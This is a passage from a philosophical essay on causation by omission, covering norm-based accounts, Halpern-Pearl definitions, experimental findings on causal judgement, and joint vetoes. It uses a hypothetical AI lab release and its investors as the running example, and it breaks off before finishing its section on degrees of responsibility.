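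He leaves three replies open. Someone might refine the accounts to deal with the revolvers. Surveys might show that people do not usually regard such absences as causes, although some causal chains would then have gaps. Or the accounts might be useful enough elsewhere to keep despite this problem. One could also apply the norm condition only to agents' omissions and treat dependence as sufficient for causation inside machines. That would not change the verdicts on Barry and Larry, but McGrath could no longer apply the same idea of the normal to promises and alarm clocks, and someone would have to explain why causation works differently when the chain runs through a person.

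A case like the single-action revolver can arise at the lab. Suppose that under the veto agreement, the holder should object only if the lab's test report shows a danger, and the report mistakenly shows none. The veto holder's silence is then normal, because the agreement requires it. The categorical claim implies that the silence is not a cause of the harm. The normal proposal implies that it is, because in the closest situations in which something stops the release in a normal way, the report shows the danger and the veto holder objects. The second answer seems better, because the veto holder's good excuse for its silence does not show that the silence had nothing to do with the harm.

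### Why people might want causes to depend on norms

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, ask what purpose a norm-dependent idea of causation could serve. They distinguish causal structure, which structural equations describe, from "actual causation", the relation we mean when we say that one particular event caused another. Knowing the structure is enough to predict what will happen and to work out what would have happened if things had been different, so they need to explain why people also make judgements about actual causation.

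Hitchcock and Knobe propose that causal judgements pick out things worth changing. Take a student who gets an F on a test. She would not have got an F if a lion had eaten the teacher, if the earth's gravity had suddenly weakened, or if she had drunk less the night before. All three statements may be true, but only the last is useful to her. On their account, when something abnormal happens, people consider what would have happened if something more normal had taken its place. If the outcome would have been different, people call the abnormal event a cause. They are much less inclined to consider replacing a normal event with an abnormal one.

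In this theory, people combine statistical, moral and legal norms, institutional policies, and norms of proper functioning into a single judgement of how normal something is. McGrath, by contrast, holds that one standard is enough to make something normal, whatever the others imply.

Hitchcock and Knobe apply the theory to an omission in a factory. Lauren's job is to oil the machines, and Jane is not supposed to do it. Lauren forgets, and a machine breaks down. The manager could prevent this in future by making Lauren do her job or by having Jane oil the machines when Lauren forgets. But Jane may then neglect her own work, and she would have to check with Lauren each time or learn to tell when a machine needs oil. People who hear the story tend to call Lauren, but not Jane, a cause of the breakdown.

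Other reasons for changing what is abnormal do not depend on how a factory runs. A remedy that relies on an unusual feature of one situation is unlikely to work in the next. It is also better to prevent a harm by stopping someone from doing wrong than by burdening someone who has done nothing wrong.

Hitchcock and Knobe claim that people's ordinary criteria for judging causes tend to pick out good targets for intervention, which makes the concept of causation worth having. The criteria may pick out a poor target in a particular case. Hitchcock and Knobe do not define a cause as a good target for intervention, or claim that people think about remedies whenever they judge causes. So on this theory, the cloud supplier's inaction would not be a cause of the harm merely because the supplier could most easily delay future releases.

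### Ranking possible situations

Halpern and Hitchcock (2015), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, turn the idea into a formal rule. They start with structural equations, call each full assignment of values to the variables a "world", and rank worlds by normality. The equations alone determine what would have happened if things had been different, and the ranking determines which of those possibilities count when we look for causes.

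Showing that something is a cause requires a world in which it is different and the effect is absent. Halpern and Hitchcock call this world a "witness", which counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual world. Their full definition adds conditions for backup causes, but these don't matter when the effect simply depends on the omission.

In their example, the weather is hot, a neighbour does not water the flowers, and the flowers die:

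D = T(1 − W)

T is 1 if the weather is hot, W is 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers, and D is 1 if they die. Writing the values in the order (T, W, D), the actual world is (1, 0, 1). The witness for the heat is (0, 0, 0), in which the weather is cool and the flowers live. The witness for the neighbour's omission is (1, 1, 0), in which the weather is hot and she waters them. Halpern and Hitchcock can represent four positions on omissions by changing the ranking:

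- For Beebee and Moore, doing nothing is always more normal than acting. The witness (1, 1, 0) therefore ranks below the actual world, and the omission is not a cause.
- For Dowe, (1, 1, 0) is at least as normal as the actual world but less normal than (0, 0, 0). The omission has some causal status, but the heat is a much better cause.
- For Lewis, the two witnesses are about equally normal, so the heat and the omission are about equally good causes. The same is true of every other neighbour's omission.
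- For McGrath, the rank of (1, 1, 0) depends on the norms that apply to the neighbour. A promise to water the flowers could raise it, and so could an agreement between neighbours to water each other's.

A formal rule that can represent all four positions does not support any one of them. Halpern and Hitchcock intend this, since they want to show that people who agree about the equations can still disagree about causes because they rank the possibilities differently.

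The details of the rule can also affect who counts as a cause. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) introduced the rule in a form that considers only possibilities *more* normal than what happened. If a man leaves work at his usual time and unusually bad traffic makes him late, the cause is the traffic, not his failure to leave earlier. Halpern and Hitchcock also admit possibilities that are equally normal. They allow some worlds to be unranked relative to each other, for example when different kinds of norm are involved, and a witness that cannot be ranked against the actual world does not count.

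Halpern and Hitchcock also use the ranking to grade causes, so that a cause with a more normal witness is a better cause. This helps with long causal chains, which they illustrate with a story they link to *Regina v. Faulkner*, an Irish case of 1877. In the story, a lit match ignites a cask of rum, the ship burns, the insurer loses a large sum, and one of its executives kills himself. The real case was a criminal appeal about the burning of a ship and involved no suicide. On their account, lighting the match is a cause of the executive's death, but its witness is quite abnormal, because the rum, the other flammable material, the insurance and the executive's instability must all stay as they were. McGrath's clause about later effects does not weaken causes with distance in this way.

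### The veto holder and the shipowner

Suppose the veto agreement requires the veto holder to read the lab's notices and object to any release that the test report shows to be dangerous. The report shows that this release is dangerous, but the veto holder leaves the notice unopened, and the retired shipowner does not pay the lab to wait. The harm depends on both omissions.

The normality ranking uses the values of (R, I₁, I₂₀₀₀, H), which stand for the release, the objection, the payment and the harm. The actual world is (1, 0, 0, 1). The witness for the veto holder is (1, 1, 0, 0), and the witness for the shipowner is (1, 0, 1, 0).

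| Account | Veto holder | Shipowner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal proposal | An objection is a normal way to stop a release under the lab's rules. The silence is a cause. | No standard makes a stranger's payment a normal way to stop it. Not paying is not a cause. |
| Categorical claim | The silence breaches the agreement, so it is abnormal and can be a cause. | Not paying is normal, so it is not a cause. |
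| Hitchcock and Knobe's theory | People consider what would have happened if the holder had objected, and call the silence a cause. | People rarely consider a payment, and do not call its absence a cause. |
| Normality ranking | (1, 1, 0, 0) is more normal than (1, 0, 0, 1). The silence is a cause. | (1, 0, 1, 0) is less normal than (1, 0, 0, 1). Not paying is not a cause. |

All four accounts exclude the shipowner. The accounts without norms could do so only by also excluding the veto holder or by relying on a norm. But this version of the case is easy, because the agreement states a duty and the veto holder breaches it.

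Suppose instead that the agreement lets the holder object for any reason or none. Silence is then not a breach, so by the categorical claim it is not a cause unless it is abnormal in some other way. On the normal proposal it is still a cause, because objecting is a normal way to stop a release under the lab's procedure. On the ranking, it is a cause if objecting and staying silent are equally normal. But if giving money to the lab is also no less normal than keeping it, the shipowner is a cause too. One could exclude him by arguing that people almost never pay labs to wait. But if investors almost never use their vetoes, the same reasoning would exclude the veto holder. So frequency alone may not separate the two, and one has to give more weight to the lab's procedure than to what usually happens.

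The accounts also disagree about a veto holder with a settled policy of never objecting. The normal proposal counts the silence as a cause, because it needs only one standard and the agreement supplies it. The ranking gives no definite answer until someone decides how the habit weighs against the agreement. If the two norms leave the witness and the actual world unranked, the silence is not a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a similar question about a neighbour whom everyone knows to be unreliable. They suspect that she may be just as culpable as a reliable neighbour who forgets, but that people may see her less as a cause because they assign some causal responsibility to the homeowner who chose her. At the lab, some of that responsibility would pass to whoever gave the veto to such a passive investor. People may judge this way, but it would be odd if an investor could make itself less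 of a cause by being reliably negligent, and McGrath's rule avoids that result.

Her rule also has an awkward result. If the shipowner had paid the lab to postpone each of its last five releases, his payments would be a regularity like Alan's weekly walks. His failure to pay a sixth time would then be a cause of the harm, but the failure of an equally rich neighbour who had never paid would not be. This is easier to accept if we distinguish causation from blame, since the shipowner did nothing wrong by stopping.

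### Whether causal facts can depend on human norms

Beebee objected that no absolute standard could settle what the drug company's silence caused. Halpern and Hitchcock describe the general worry that if causation depends on norms, it seems subjective, because people disagree about what is normal, and socially constructed, because people make laws and policies. It would also seem value-laden, context-dependent and vague.

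In the lab case, suppose the lab and the veto holder amend their agreement the night before the deadline, so that the holder no longer has to object to dangerous releases. The model and the release stay the same, but by the categorical claim, the amendment could mean that the holder's silence is no longer a cause of the harm.

Halpern and Hitchcock reply that we should look for objectivity in the causal structure, not in actual causation. The amendment does not alter the lab's equation, and everyone can still agree that an objection would have prevented the harm. They see actual causation as a more specialised idea that people use after the event to assign causal responsibility. They add that a choice of norms is open to rational criticism. A lawyer who argues that a defendant caused a harm has to defend her view of what was normal.

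This answers the objection that norm-based accounts make causation entirely a matter of opinion. But the objective part of their account treats the veto holder and the shipowner alike, so anyone who says that the investor's silence caused the harm and the stranger's did not is relying on a norm, and needs to be able to defend it.

McGrath replies differently. She agrees that there would be causes and effects in a world without people, and her account allows for this, because rain can be normal in April whether or not anyone expects it. To those who say that natural relations such as gravity have nothing normative about them, she answers that scientists have discovered norms in nature: Newton found what force bodies normally exert on one another, and Darwin found that a peacock's tail normally attracts a mate. The peacock example is more convincing, because a tail can fail to do what such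 tails are for. If two bodies attracted each other with a different force, we would conclude that Newton's law was wrong, not that the bodies had malfunctioned. In any case, natural norms do not help with the lab, where the standards come from agreements and company rules.

Even if norms do not belong in causation itself, she can fall back on the claim that her proposal describes when people are willing to call an omission a cause, which any rival theory has to explain. McDonald (2024), in *Norms in Actual Causation*, accepts that norms partly govern people's causal judgements but denies that this supports a normative theory of causation. She argues that two main reasons for thinking it does each give better support to a non-normative theory. If McDonald is right, a defender of Lewis could accept all the evidence about people's judgements and still hold that all 3,002 omissions at the lab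 are causes.

### Whether the duty already assumes the blame

Norm-based accounts may also seem circular when we use them to hold someone responsible. Suppose a critic argues that the veto holder is responsible for the harm because its silence caused the harm, and that its silence was a cause because it was supposed to object. If "supposed to object" just means "responsible for the harm if it doesn't object", the critic has assumed the conclusion.

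But a duty to object differs from blame for what follows. The veto holder has the duty before the ten days run out, whether or not the release turns out to be harmful. Blame also requires that harm occur and that the holder have no excuse. If the holder stays silent but the regulator halts the release in time, the holder has breached its duty, but there is no harm to blame it for. If the lab sends its notice to the wrong address, the holder may have failed to do what the agreement called for, and the harm may depend on that failure, but the holder has an excuse. Hitchcock and Knobe separate norms from blame more clearly with the example of a machine that short-circuits when a red wire touches the battery along with a black one. Although a wire can't be blamed, the red wire's position violates a norm of proper functioning, because only the black wire is supposed to touch the battery.

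This removes the circularity only if we can identify the norm without first knowing what caused the harm. Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a department that forbids professors from taking pens from the receptionist's desk. We can tell that a professor has broken this rule without knowing whether he caused the later shortage of pens, but we couldn't if the rule were "don't cause problems".

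An investor's duties could take either form. "Object if the test report shows a serious danger" is like the rule about pens, because we can check the investor's conduct against the report. "Do not cause serious harm" is circular when the harm comes about through an omission, because we must know whether the investor's silence was a cause before we can say whether it broke the rule. "Prevent serious harm if you can" is not circular, since we can use the lab's equation to find who could have prevented the harm. But the shipowner could have prevented it too, so under such a general duty he and the other outsiders would count as causes again.

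The reasoning becomes circular again if the critic argues that the veto holder has to object because its silence would otherwise cause the harm. The critic is then using causation to establish the duty and the duty to establish causation. This problem does not arise if the veto holder has to object because it agreed to, since that duty does not depend on any claim about causation.

McGrath's account offers another solution, because her standards need not be duties. The lab's procedure makes an objection a normal way to stop a release, even if the veto holder is free to stay silent. The veto holder's silence can then be a cause without any duty to object, and duty matters only when we decide whether to blame it. But causation then does less to settle who is responsible. The hit man who doesn't shoot Mr. Big is also a cause of Mr. Big's boarding the plane, though he had no duty to shoot.

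The distinction between duty and blame removes most of the circularity when an agreement or rule states in advance what an investor should do, but it does not help a critic when the duty itself is in dispute. Suppose the investor says that its veto existed only to protect its money, and that it had no duty to use the veto for anyone else's safety. The critic cannot argue that the investor's silence caused the harm and must therefore have been a breach. She has to establish the duty on other grounds, such as the wording of the agreement, the investor's role or the law.

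## What experiments on causal judgments found

Philosophers on every side of this dispute appeal to what people would say about cases like the gardener and the queen. Since 2007, experimenters have tested what people actually say by giving them short stories. They usually change one detail, such as whose job it was to act, and see whether people's judgements about causes change.

### Rules and absences

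Halpern and Hitchcock's example of professors who are not allowed to take pens comes from an experiment by Knobe and Fraser (2008), in *Causal judgment and moral judgment*. Administrative assistants are allowed to take pens from the receptionist's desk, but in practice both groups usually do. An assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. If either of them had left a pen, she would have had one. *Causation, Norms, and Omissions*, by Clarke, Shepherd and colleagues, reports that participants gave the statement that the professor caused the problem an average rating of 5.2 on a scale of 1 to 7, and the same statement about the assistant 2.8. Since both groups usually took pens, frequency does not explain the gap.

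Hitchcock and Knobe found a similar gap in their story about the short circuit. The red wire, which was not supposed to touch the battery, scored 4.9, and the black wire scored 2.7.

These experiments were about events, but *The Folk Probably Don't Think What You Think They Think* (Machery and Livengood, 2007) reports judgments about absences. In one story, Susan climbs a rope to the rafters of a gym. She would not have got there if the rope had broken, but most participants disagreed that its not breaking caused her to reach the rafters. The average rating was 2.73, and it was not significantly different (3.06) when the story described the rope as old and worn.

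This result is more awkward for Lewis's account than for McGrath's. Ropes are not supposed to break, so a break would not be a normal way of keeping Susan from the rafters. McGrath's account therefore also implies that the absence of a break was not a cause. The rope is not an agent, so the result is not evidence of how people judge omissions.

### Two drivers

Clarke and colleagues compared two drivers, Greta, who has a green light, and Rachel, who has a red light but isn't paying attention. Neither stops, and their cars collide. The experimenters asked whether a driver's conduct was "one of the causes", so that participants would not feel they had to pick a single culprit. Among 587 online workers, Rachel's conduct scored 5.96 on average and Greta's 3.30. Some participants also read that the collision had many causes and would not have happened if Greta had acted differently, but this made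 no detectable difference.

The result weakens Lewis's defence that people call some omissions non-causes only because mentioning them would be misleading. If that were the whole explanation, the wording and the reminders should have raised Greta's rating. However, the experiment could not rule out that even "one of the causes" suggests Greta was to blame. About 38% of participants agreed at least slightly that she was a cause, so many people may use the word "cause" as Lewis does.

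People did not treat omissions more leniently than acts. In a second experiment, with 197 participants, Rachel's turning left scored 6.08 and her not braking scored 5.98. But a driver who enters a junction also fails to stop, and Clarke and colleagues accept that their descriptions of the act and the omission may have been too similar. *Omissions, Causation, and Modality* (Henne, 2019) describes an "omission effect": people are less inclined to call an omission a cause than they are an act with the same outcome. So it is uncertain whether people would judge an investor's silence as harshly as a vote for the release.

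In a third experiment, with 144 participants, the traffic light malfunctions and shows green to both drivers. This resembles the case of the veto holder who stays silent because the lab's test report mistakenly shows no danger. Participants gave the malfunction a score of 6.13 and Rachel's not stopping a score of 4.58, close to the neutral point of 4. The categorical claim implies that her omission was not a cause. The normal proposal implies that it was, because a working light would have shown red to at least one driver, and stopping would then have been normal. The participants' answers do not clearly favour either view.

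In a final experiment, a physics student in the story says that Greta's driving was also a cause, "considering the physics of the situation". Greta's rating was then 4.62, still lower than Rachel's 5.71.

### A ball game and an unoiled machine

Both drivers took part in the collision, so neither is much like the Queen or the shipowner. Henne and colleagues tested people who only failed to help. In their invented game, Bash Ball, Runners try to enter the other team's zone and Bashers try to hit them with balls. Zach, a Basher, doesn't tell his teammate Harmon where the opposing Basher is, and Harmon gets hit and is out.

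Among participants who read that Bashers may talk to their own Runners, 21 of 29 (72%) agreed that Zach's silence caused Harmon to go out. Among those who read that the rules forbid it, 7 of 29 (24%) agreed. In both versions, Harmon would have stayed in if Zach had told him.

Zach may speak, but no rule requires him to, so he resembles a veto holder that may object for any reason or none. Henne and colleagues count his silence as abnormal because his team wants to win. The result suggests that people may call silence a cause even when it breaches no explicit duty, if they expect the silent party to use its power for a shared aim. People may not expect this of an investor, whose aim may be to protect its money. The game also compares a permitted act with a forbidden one, but nobody forbids the shipowner to pay.

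The second story is more like the lab's case. Janet is supposed to oil a machine. Neither she nor her colleague Kate does, and it breaks down. In one version Kate is the backup, and in the other oiling is not her job. Each participant judged both women. The table shows the share who agreed that each omission caused the breakdown.

| Version | Janet's omission | Kate's omission |
|---|---|---|
| Kate is the backup (37 people) | 95% | 92% |
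| Oiling is not Kate's job (28 people) | 96% | 21% |

Kate, the backup, resembles a party with oversight duties because her task is to act if the person responsible for the work fails. Similarly, a veto holder with a duty to object to dangerous releases must act if the lab starts one, which it should not do. People's agreement that Janet was a cause hardly changed when they also counted Kate as one, so they did not seem to divide a fixed amount of causation between the two. If they judge the lab in the same way, an overseer's failure would not make the lab seem less of a cause, and the lab's decision to start the release would not excuse the overseer.

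The comparison has limits. Kate could oil the machine herself, while an overseer can often only stop others. The story makes her role clear, but an investor may dispute what its role was. Even in the version where oiling is not her job, Kate is a colleague, not a stranger, so that version does not show how people would judge the shipowner.

Neither story distinguishes McGrath's view from the categorical claim. When Kate is the backup, her failure to oil the machine is abnormal, and oiling it would have been a normal way for her to prevent the breakdown. When oiling is not her job, neither is true.

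Henne and colleagues also tested acts that make no difference on their own. In their scenario, two flatmates each took a dollar without permission from a jar that held two, and Kathy then couldn't buy milk. When she needed only one dollar, each theft made the difference, and participants gave each a causal rating of 5.14 out of 7. When she needed both dollars, she couldn't have bought milk even if one flatmate had put a dollar back, but the ratings were higher, at 6.07 and 6.19. So people don't require an outcome to depend on an act to call that act a cause, at least when both people broke a rule.

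### Memory and careful thinking

People sometimes answer the question they think an experimenter has in mind, or give an answer that seems socially acceptable. Henne and colleagues tried to avoid this by testing memory. Earlier research had found that readers who know Max owed Sam money are more likely to misremember "Max gave Sam the money" as "Max paid". In the new test, 136 people read that Kate's not oiling the machine "allowed" it to break down, and later filled in the missing verb. When Kate was the backup, 71% wrongly remembered a form of "cause", compared with 48% when oiling was not her job.

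The gap is evidence that norms affect more than people's guesses about the experimenter. But even when Kate had no duty, nearly half the participants remembered the word "caused", more than the 21% who called her omission a cause when asked directly. This fits poorly with the claim that people don't see omissions as causes when they violate no norm.

The answers might also be hasty. Henne and colleagues used a three-question test of whether people resist a quick wrong answer. Among 113 philosophy students, high and low scorers did not differ detectably in how they judged Kate's omission.

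A similar test with 148 economics students addressed Beebee's view that people mistake explanations for causes. Some students rated whether Kate's omission *caused* the breakdown, and others rated whether the machine broke down *because* of it. The averages were 10.73 and 10.63 on a 14-point scale, and careful thinkers answered like everyone else. Henne and colleagues think this is a problem for Beebee, since careful thinkers should be less prone to the mistake, but they say that a negative result needs further study. Beebee could also reply that the ratings would be similar if almost everyone confused explanations with causes.

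### When people see all the possibilities

Henne later questioned how general the effect of norms is. A broken norm may matter only because it draws attention to what would have happened otherwise. If so, showing people the possibilities should make the effect disappear.

He used pictures of a machine that plays music when a blue wire is *not* touching a battery. A safety switch determines whether the wire is supposed to touch it. Participants saw up to three situations:

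1. The wire is off the battery and music plays.
2. The wire touches the battery and no music plays.
3. The wire is off the battery and no music plays.

Participants then chose whether the wire not touching the battery "causes" or "allows" the music. According to the theory Henne was testing, the third situation is compatible with "allows" but not with "causes".

In an experiment with 852 people, those who saw only the first situation chose "causes" more often if the wire was supposed to touch the battery. Among those who saw all three situations, he detected no effect of the norm. He then told another 557 people which combinations were physically impossible. He again detected no effect of the norm, and the possibilities the participants had considered predicted their choice of verb. He reports a similar result from an experiment about two players of a football video game.

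These results do not refute the earlier ones, because choosing between "causes" and "allows" is different from deciding whether an omission is a cause at all, and failing to detect an effect does not prove there is none. But even where the norm made a difference, its effect was small, at 0.12 on a measure from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 in the ball game.

If the theory is right, "allowed" is the better verb for the veto holder's silence, because the regulator might have stepped in and prevented the harm even though the veto holder stayed silent. But this is equally true of the shipowner. So explaining the lab's equation to people might narrow the gap between the two by making the veto holder seem less of a cause, rather than by making the shipowner seem more of one.

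### Why norms affect the answers

In *Person as scientist, person as moralist*, Knobe distinguishes the view that moral considerations are part of how people ordinarily judge causes from the view that they interfere with an ability that has nothing to do with morality. Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, divide the explanations further and ask what each predicts about rules unrelated to the harm.

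| Explanation | Why a breach raises ratings | Should an irrelevant rule matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Alternatives | People imagine the agent obeying the rule and see that the harm would not have happened. | No |
| Two meanings | "Caused" can mean "is accountable for", and people sometimes answer that question. | It can |
| Responsibility | Responsibility is part of the ordinary idea of a cause. | No, because the rule has no bearing on responsibility for the harm |
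| Bias | People want to blame the rule-breaker and exaggerate that person's causal role to justify it. | Yes |

In five experiments with 2,688 participants, Güver and Kneer found that people judged agents who had broken an irrelevant or silly rule to be more of a cause of the outcome. Suppose a rollerblader collides with a pedestrian who has stepped in front of him. A rule requiring him to wear a helmet is irrelevant, because his helmet would not have protected her. A silly rule might allow skating on the footpath except in a grey shirt. What the agents knew, wanted or could have foreseen did not explain the effect. Güver and Kneer conclude that the wish to blame distorts causal judgements, though they accept that the "two meanings" explanation also fits the result.

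A defender of the "alternatives" explanation might reply that Mark could have avoided the collision by obeying the silly rule and staying off the footpath. This reply depends on people imagining him staying away rather than changing his shirt.

It is also hard to explain judgments about the red wire and the broken traffic light in terms of blame, because nobody can hold these objects morally responsible. Hitchcock and Knobe found the same pattern when the outcome was good. But Clarke and colleagues point out that we can say a faulty part is "to blame" without making a moral judgement.

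An experiment using the lab example could separate the explanations more cleanly. Three veto holders each let the ten days pass. The first has broken no rule, the second had a duty to object, and the third had no such duty but filed its annual accounts late. Filing on time would not have stopped the release, so if people rate the late filer as more of a cause than the first holder, either blame is affecting their answers or they are using "cause" to express accountability. Asking separately who is accountable would help to tell these apart, because the late filer's higher rating should then disappear if people were using "cause" to express accountability. If the effect of the duty to object disappears when people see every way the release could have been stopped, that would favour the "alternatives" explanation.

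What an agent knows may also matter. Güver and Kneer cite findings by Kirfel and Phillips that people do not see an agent as more of a cause when it breaks a norm unknowingly. A veto holder that left the lab's notice unopened did not know that the report showed a danger, so people might be less willing to call its silence a cause. But it should have read the notice, and that negligence may affect their judgment.

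### How far the findings reach

Most participants were students or online workers, and many of the online workers were paid less than a dollar. The main results for the ball game and the machine come from groups of 28 to 37 people. Those are the sizes after Henne and colleagues excluded about a fifth of participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks or giving incomplete answers. In *Demoralizing causation*, Danks, Rose and Machery (2013) argue more generally that claims about the influence of norms on causal thinking go too far because they rest on one narrow type of data.

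People's answers do not always match the formal theories either. *Following the FAD* tested Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ranking on variations of a simple story and found that it did not match people's answers in several of them.

The agents in these stories are individuals or parts of machines, not investors, boards or AI labs. The nearest business case is an experiment by Knobe, described in Henne's *Cause by Omission and Norms* (2013), about a CEO who starts a programme with a side effect on the environment. When the side effect was harmful, 82% of participants said that the CEO brought it about intentionally, and when it was helpful, 77% said that he did not. But this experiment concerns one person's intentions, and he acted rather than failing to act. A company's silence may come from a committee, or from nobody in particular, and people may judge it differently from Kate's. We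 can therefore expect from the 92% figure for the backup that people would call a negligent overseer a cause, but we can't use it to estimate how many would.

### What ordinary judgements can show about causation

Even a perfect survey would record only what people call causes. Clarke and colleagues explain that how such a survey bears on causation itself depends on what a concept is. On one view, a concept sets out the conditions a thing must meet to fall under it. Lewis said he was analysing the concept of causation, so on this view his theory is wrong if people's concept excludes omissions that violate no norm. On another view, a concept reflects a person's beliefs about the world, which may be mistaken. A survey can then reveal people's theory of causation without showing that the theory is true.

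Henne and colleagues hold that ordinary use of the word "causation" partly determines what it refers to, and that this use involves norms. Bernstein disagrees, in a passage that Henne quotes. She thinks studies of norms may be relevant to the metaphysics of causation but cannot describe the causal structure that would exist without norms.

The weight these judgements deserve also depends on why people make them. If people are saying who is accountable, their answers are not about causation, and Lewis can accept all of them. If the wish to blame distorts their answers, the answers are poor evidence for any theory. The findings help McGrath most if norms are part of the ordinary idea of a cause, but then the effect of silly rules needs explaining, since hardly anyone would think that the colour of Mark's shirt should decide whether he caused a collision.

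## Several parties who could have acted: vetoes, votes and joint powers

In the experiment with the jar of dollars, participants called each flatmate's theft a cause, although Kathy still could not have bought the milk if only one of them had put a dollar back. Investors and directors often share power over a company in a similar way. For example, two investors may have to act together to block a decision, and passing one takes several votes. How they share power affects who counts as a cause, apart from the question of who had a duty to use it.

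### Three ways to share a power

In the lab case, one objection from the veto holder would have stopped the release. Suppose instead that two investors each hold such a veto. V₁ is 1 if the first investor objects and 0 if it stays silent, and V₂ works the same way for the second:

H = R(1 − V₁)(1 − V₂)

The lab starts the release and both investors stay silent. As in the lab's original equation, either objection would have set H to 0, so each silence is a but-for cause. Neither investor can defend its silence on the ground that the other could also have objected.

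In the second case, the release stops only if both investors object:

H = R(1 − V₁V₂)

If only one investor had objected, V₁V₂ would still be 0 and the harm would still have happened. Either investor's silence was enough for the harm, just as either gunman's bullet was enough for the death. Neither investor is therefore a cause on the but-for test, although together they could have prevented the harm.

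In the third case, the lab's seven directors vote on whether to start the release, and four votes carry it. Each Y is 1 if a director votes in favour:

R = 1 if Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y₇ ≥ 4, and otherwise R = 0

All seven vote in favour of the release. If one had voted against it, the other six votes would still have carried it, so no single vote changes the outcome.

A payment from the retired shipowner would still have prevented the harm on its own. So on the but-for test, he is a cause and a director who voted for the release is not. Voting is an act, so the test gives odd results for acts as well as omissions. If the vote had been 4–3, each of the four directors who voted for the release would have been a cause. Any of them could have avoided being one by persuading a fifth director to vote for it too.

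### The Halpern-Pearl definitions

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a definition of causation that covers such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, compares three versions: the original from 2001, an update from 2005 and his own modification. All three have the same basic conditions:

1. The candidate cause and the effect both happened.
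2. In some permitted "contingency", a setting of the other variables, the effect would not have happened if the candidate had been different.
3. The candidate contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing would also be a cause.

The versions differ on which contingencies they permit. The original lets us give other variables values they did not actually have. In that contingency, the effect must still happen if the candidate cause keeps its actual value, even when we restore the actual values of variables linking the candidate to the effect. The update adds that the effect must still happen if we make only some of the changes. This matters when A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under the original definition, A's loading the gun is a cause of the death, because it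 would have mattered if B had fired and C had not. Under the update it is not a cause, because if we change only C's shot, the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun. The modified version is stricter and simpler, since it lets us hold other variables only at their actual values.

For the joint veto, the original and updated definitions let us consider a contingency in which the second investor objects. The equation becomes H = R(1 − V₁), so the harm depends on the first investor's silence. That silence is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the second investor's. On the modified definition, V₂ has to stay at 0 when we change only V₁, so the harm still occurs. The same is true if we change only V₂. Changing both to 1 prevents the harm, so the two silences together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

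The board vote is similar. On the original definition, each of the seven votes is a cause, because it would have been decisive if three other directors had voted against. On the modified definition, any four of the votes together are a cause, so each vote is part of a cause. Each vote belongs to 20 of the 35 possible groups of four.

This disagreement is partly about words. Halpern remarks that what we ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes on his modified definition. That definition has the advantage of distinguishing the joint veto, where it counts each silence as only part of a cause, from the two separate vetoes, where all three versions count each silence as a cause in its own right.

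The original and updated versions also give wrong results in some votes, as Halpern shows with an example from Livengood. In a version adapted to the lab, the board can release the model, delay it or order an outside review, and the option with the most votes wins. Five directors vote for release, two for delay and none for review. If two of the five had voted for review instead, the count would have been 3–2–2. If one of the directors who voted for delay had also switched to review, release would have tied with review and not won. So on the original and updated definitions, that director's vote for *delay* is a cause of the release. On the modified definition, it is neither a cause nor part of one. Sartorio's *The Causal and the Moral* (2003) proposes a constraint that would also rule it out: if something caused an effect, its absence would not have caused the effect. A vote for release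 from the same director would have been a cause of the release, so the vote for delay cannot have been one too.

Shareholders, unlike directors, usually have different numbers of votes. Halpern discusses two companies that dump 100 and 60 kilograms of pollutant into a river, where 80 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. The first company is a cause on all three versions. On the original and updated versions, the second is also a cause if the first could have dumped, say, 50 kilograms, because the second's 60 would then have made the difference. It is not a cause if the first could only have dumped 100 kilograms or nothing. If a release needs 80 votes, and shareholders with 100 and 60 votes both support it, the smaller shareholder is a cause on those two versions only if the larger one was free to split its votes, which seems to have little to do with what the smaller one did.

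### Timing and the choice of variables

Halpern and Pearl designed their definition of causation partly for cases in which one potential cause takes effect before another can. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle without her throw, but her throw is a cause and his is not. Their *Causes and Explanations* (2005) gets this result by adding variables for whose rock hits the bottle.

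A joint veto can work like this if the investors have different deadlines. Suppose the first must object by day five and the second by day ten, and both miss their deadlines. After day five, the investors can no longer block the release. With variables for when the block fails, all three versions count the first investor's silence as a cause but not the second's, although the harm would have happened even if the first had objected.

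But someone could add similar variables when both investors have the same deadline. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. He adds one variable, for a fire due to the match alone, and the lightning becomes the only cause. He regards this as a strength, because the choice of variables reflects what we care about. But at the lab, a lawyer for the second investor could add a variable for "the block failed only because the second investor was silent", and her client would no longer be even part of a cause. One could object that this result relies on an abnormal possibility, in which the first investor objects, the second does not, and the release stops anyway. That objection uses the normality ranking, so whether the second investor counts as a cause would no longer depend only on how the power is structured.

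The choice of variables also matters for outsiders. All three versions count the shipowner as a cause, because each counts anything that passes the but-for test. They also include many people who could not have stopped a lab alone but could have helped to stop it. Suppose the lab would have waited in return for a billion dollars, and a million people could each have given a thousand. No single gift would have been enough, so the but-for test excludes all of these people. On the original definition, each person's failure to give is a cause, and on the modified definition it is part of one.

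Halpern and Pearl consider a hospital with 100 doctors, one of whom is assigned to a patient and forgets to treat him. Any of the other 99 could have given him the medicine. Their failures to do so are causes if the model has variables for what they did, and not otherwise. Halpern and Pearl welcome this dependence on the model because it lets people argue about which model represents the situation better. But the obvious reason for leaving out the other 99 is that the hospital did not assign them to the patient. If we leave the shipowner out of the lab's equation for a similar reason, we have already applied a norm in choosing the variables.

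### Degrees of responsibility

Even if every vote in a 7–0 decision is a cause, each seems to matter less than a vote in a 4–3 decision. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), measure the difference with a "degree of responsibility", based on the original definition:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the party's conduct. In an 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each voter in the majority has a degree of 1. Anyone who is not a cause has a degree of 0.

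The same rule gives these results for the lab:

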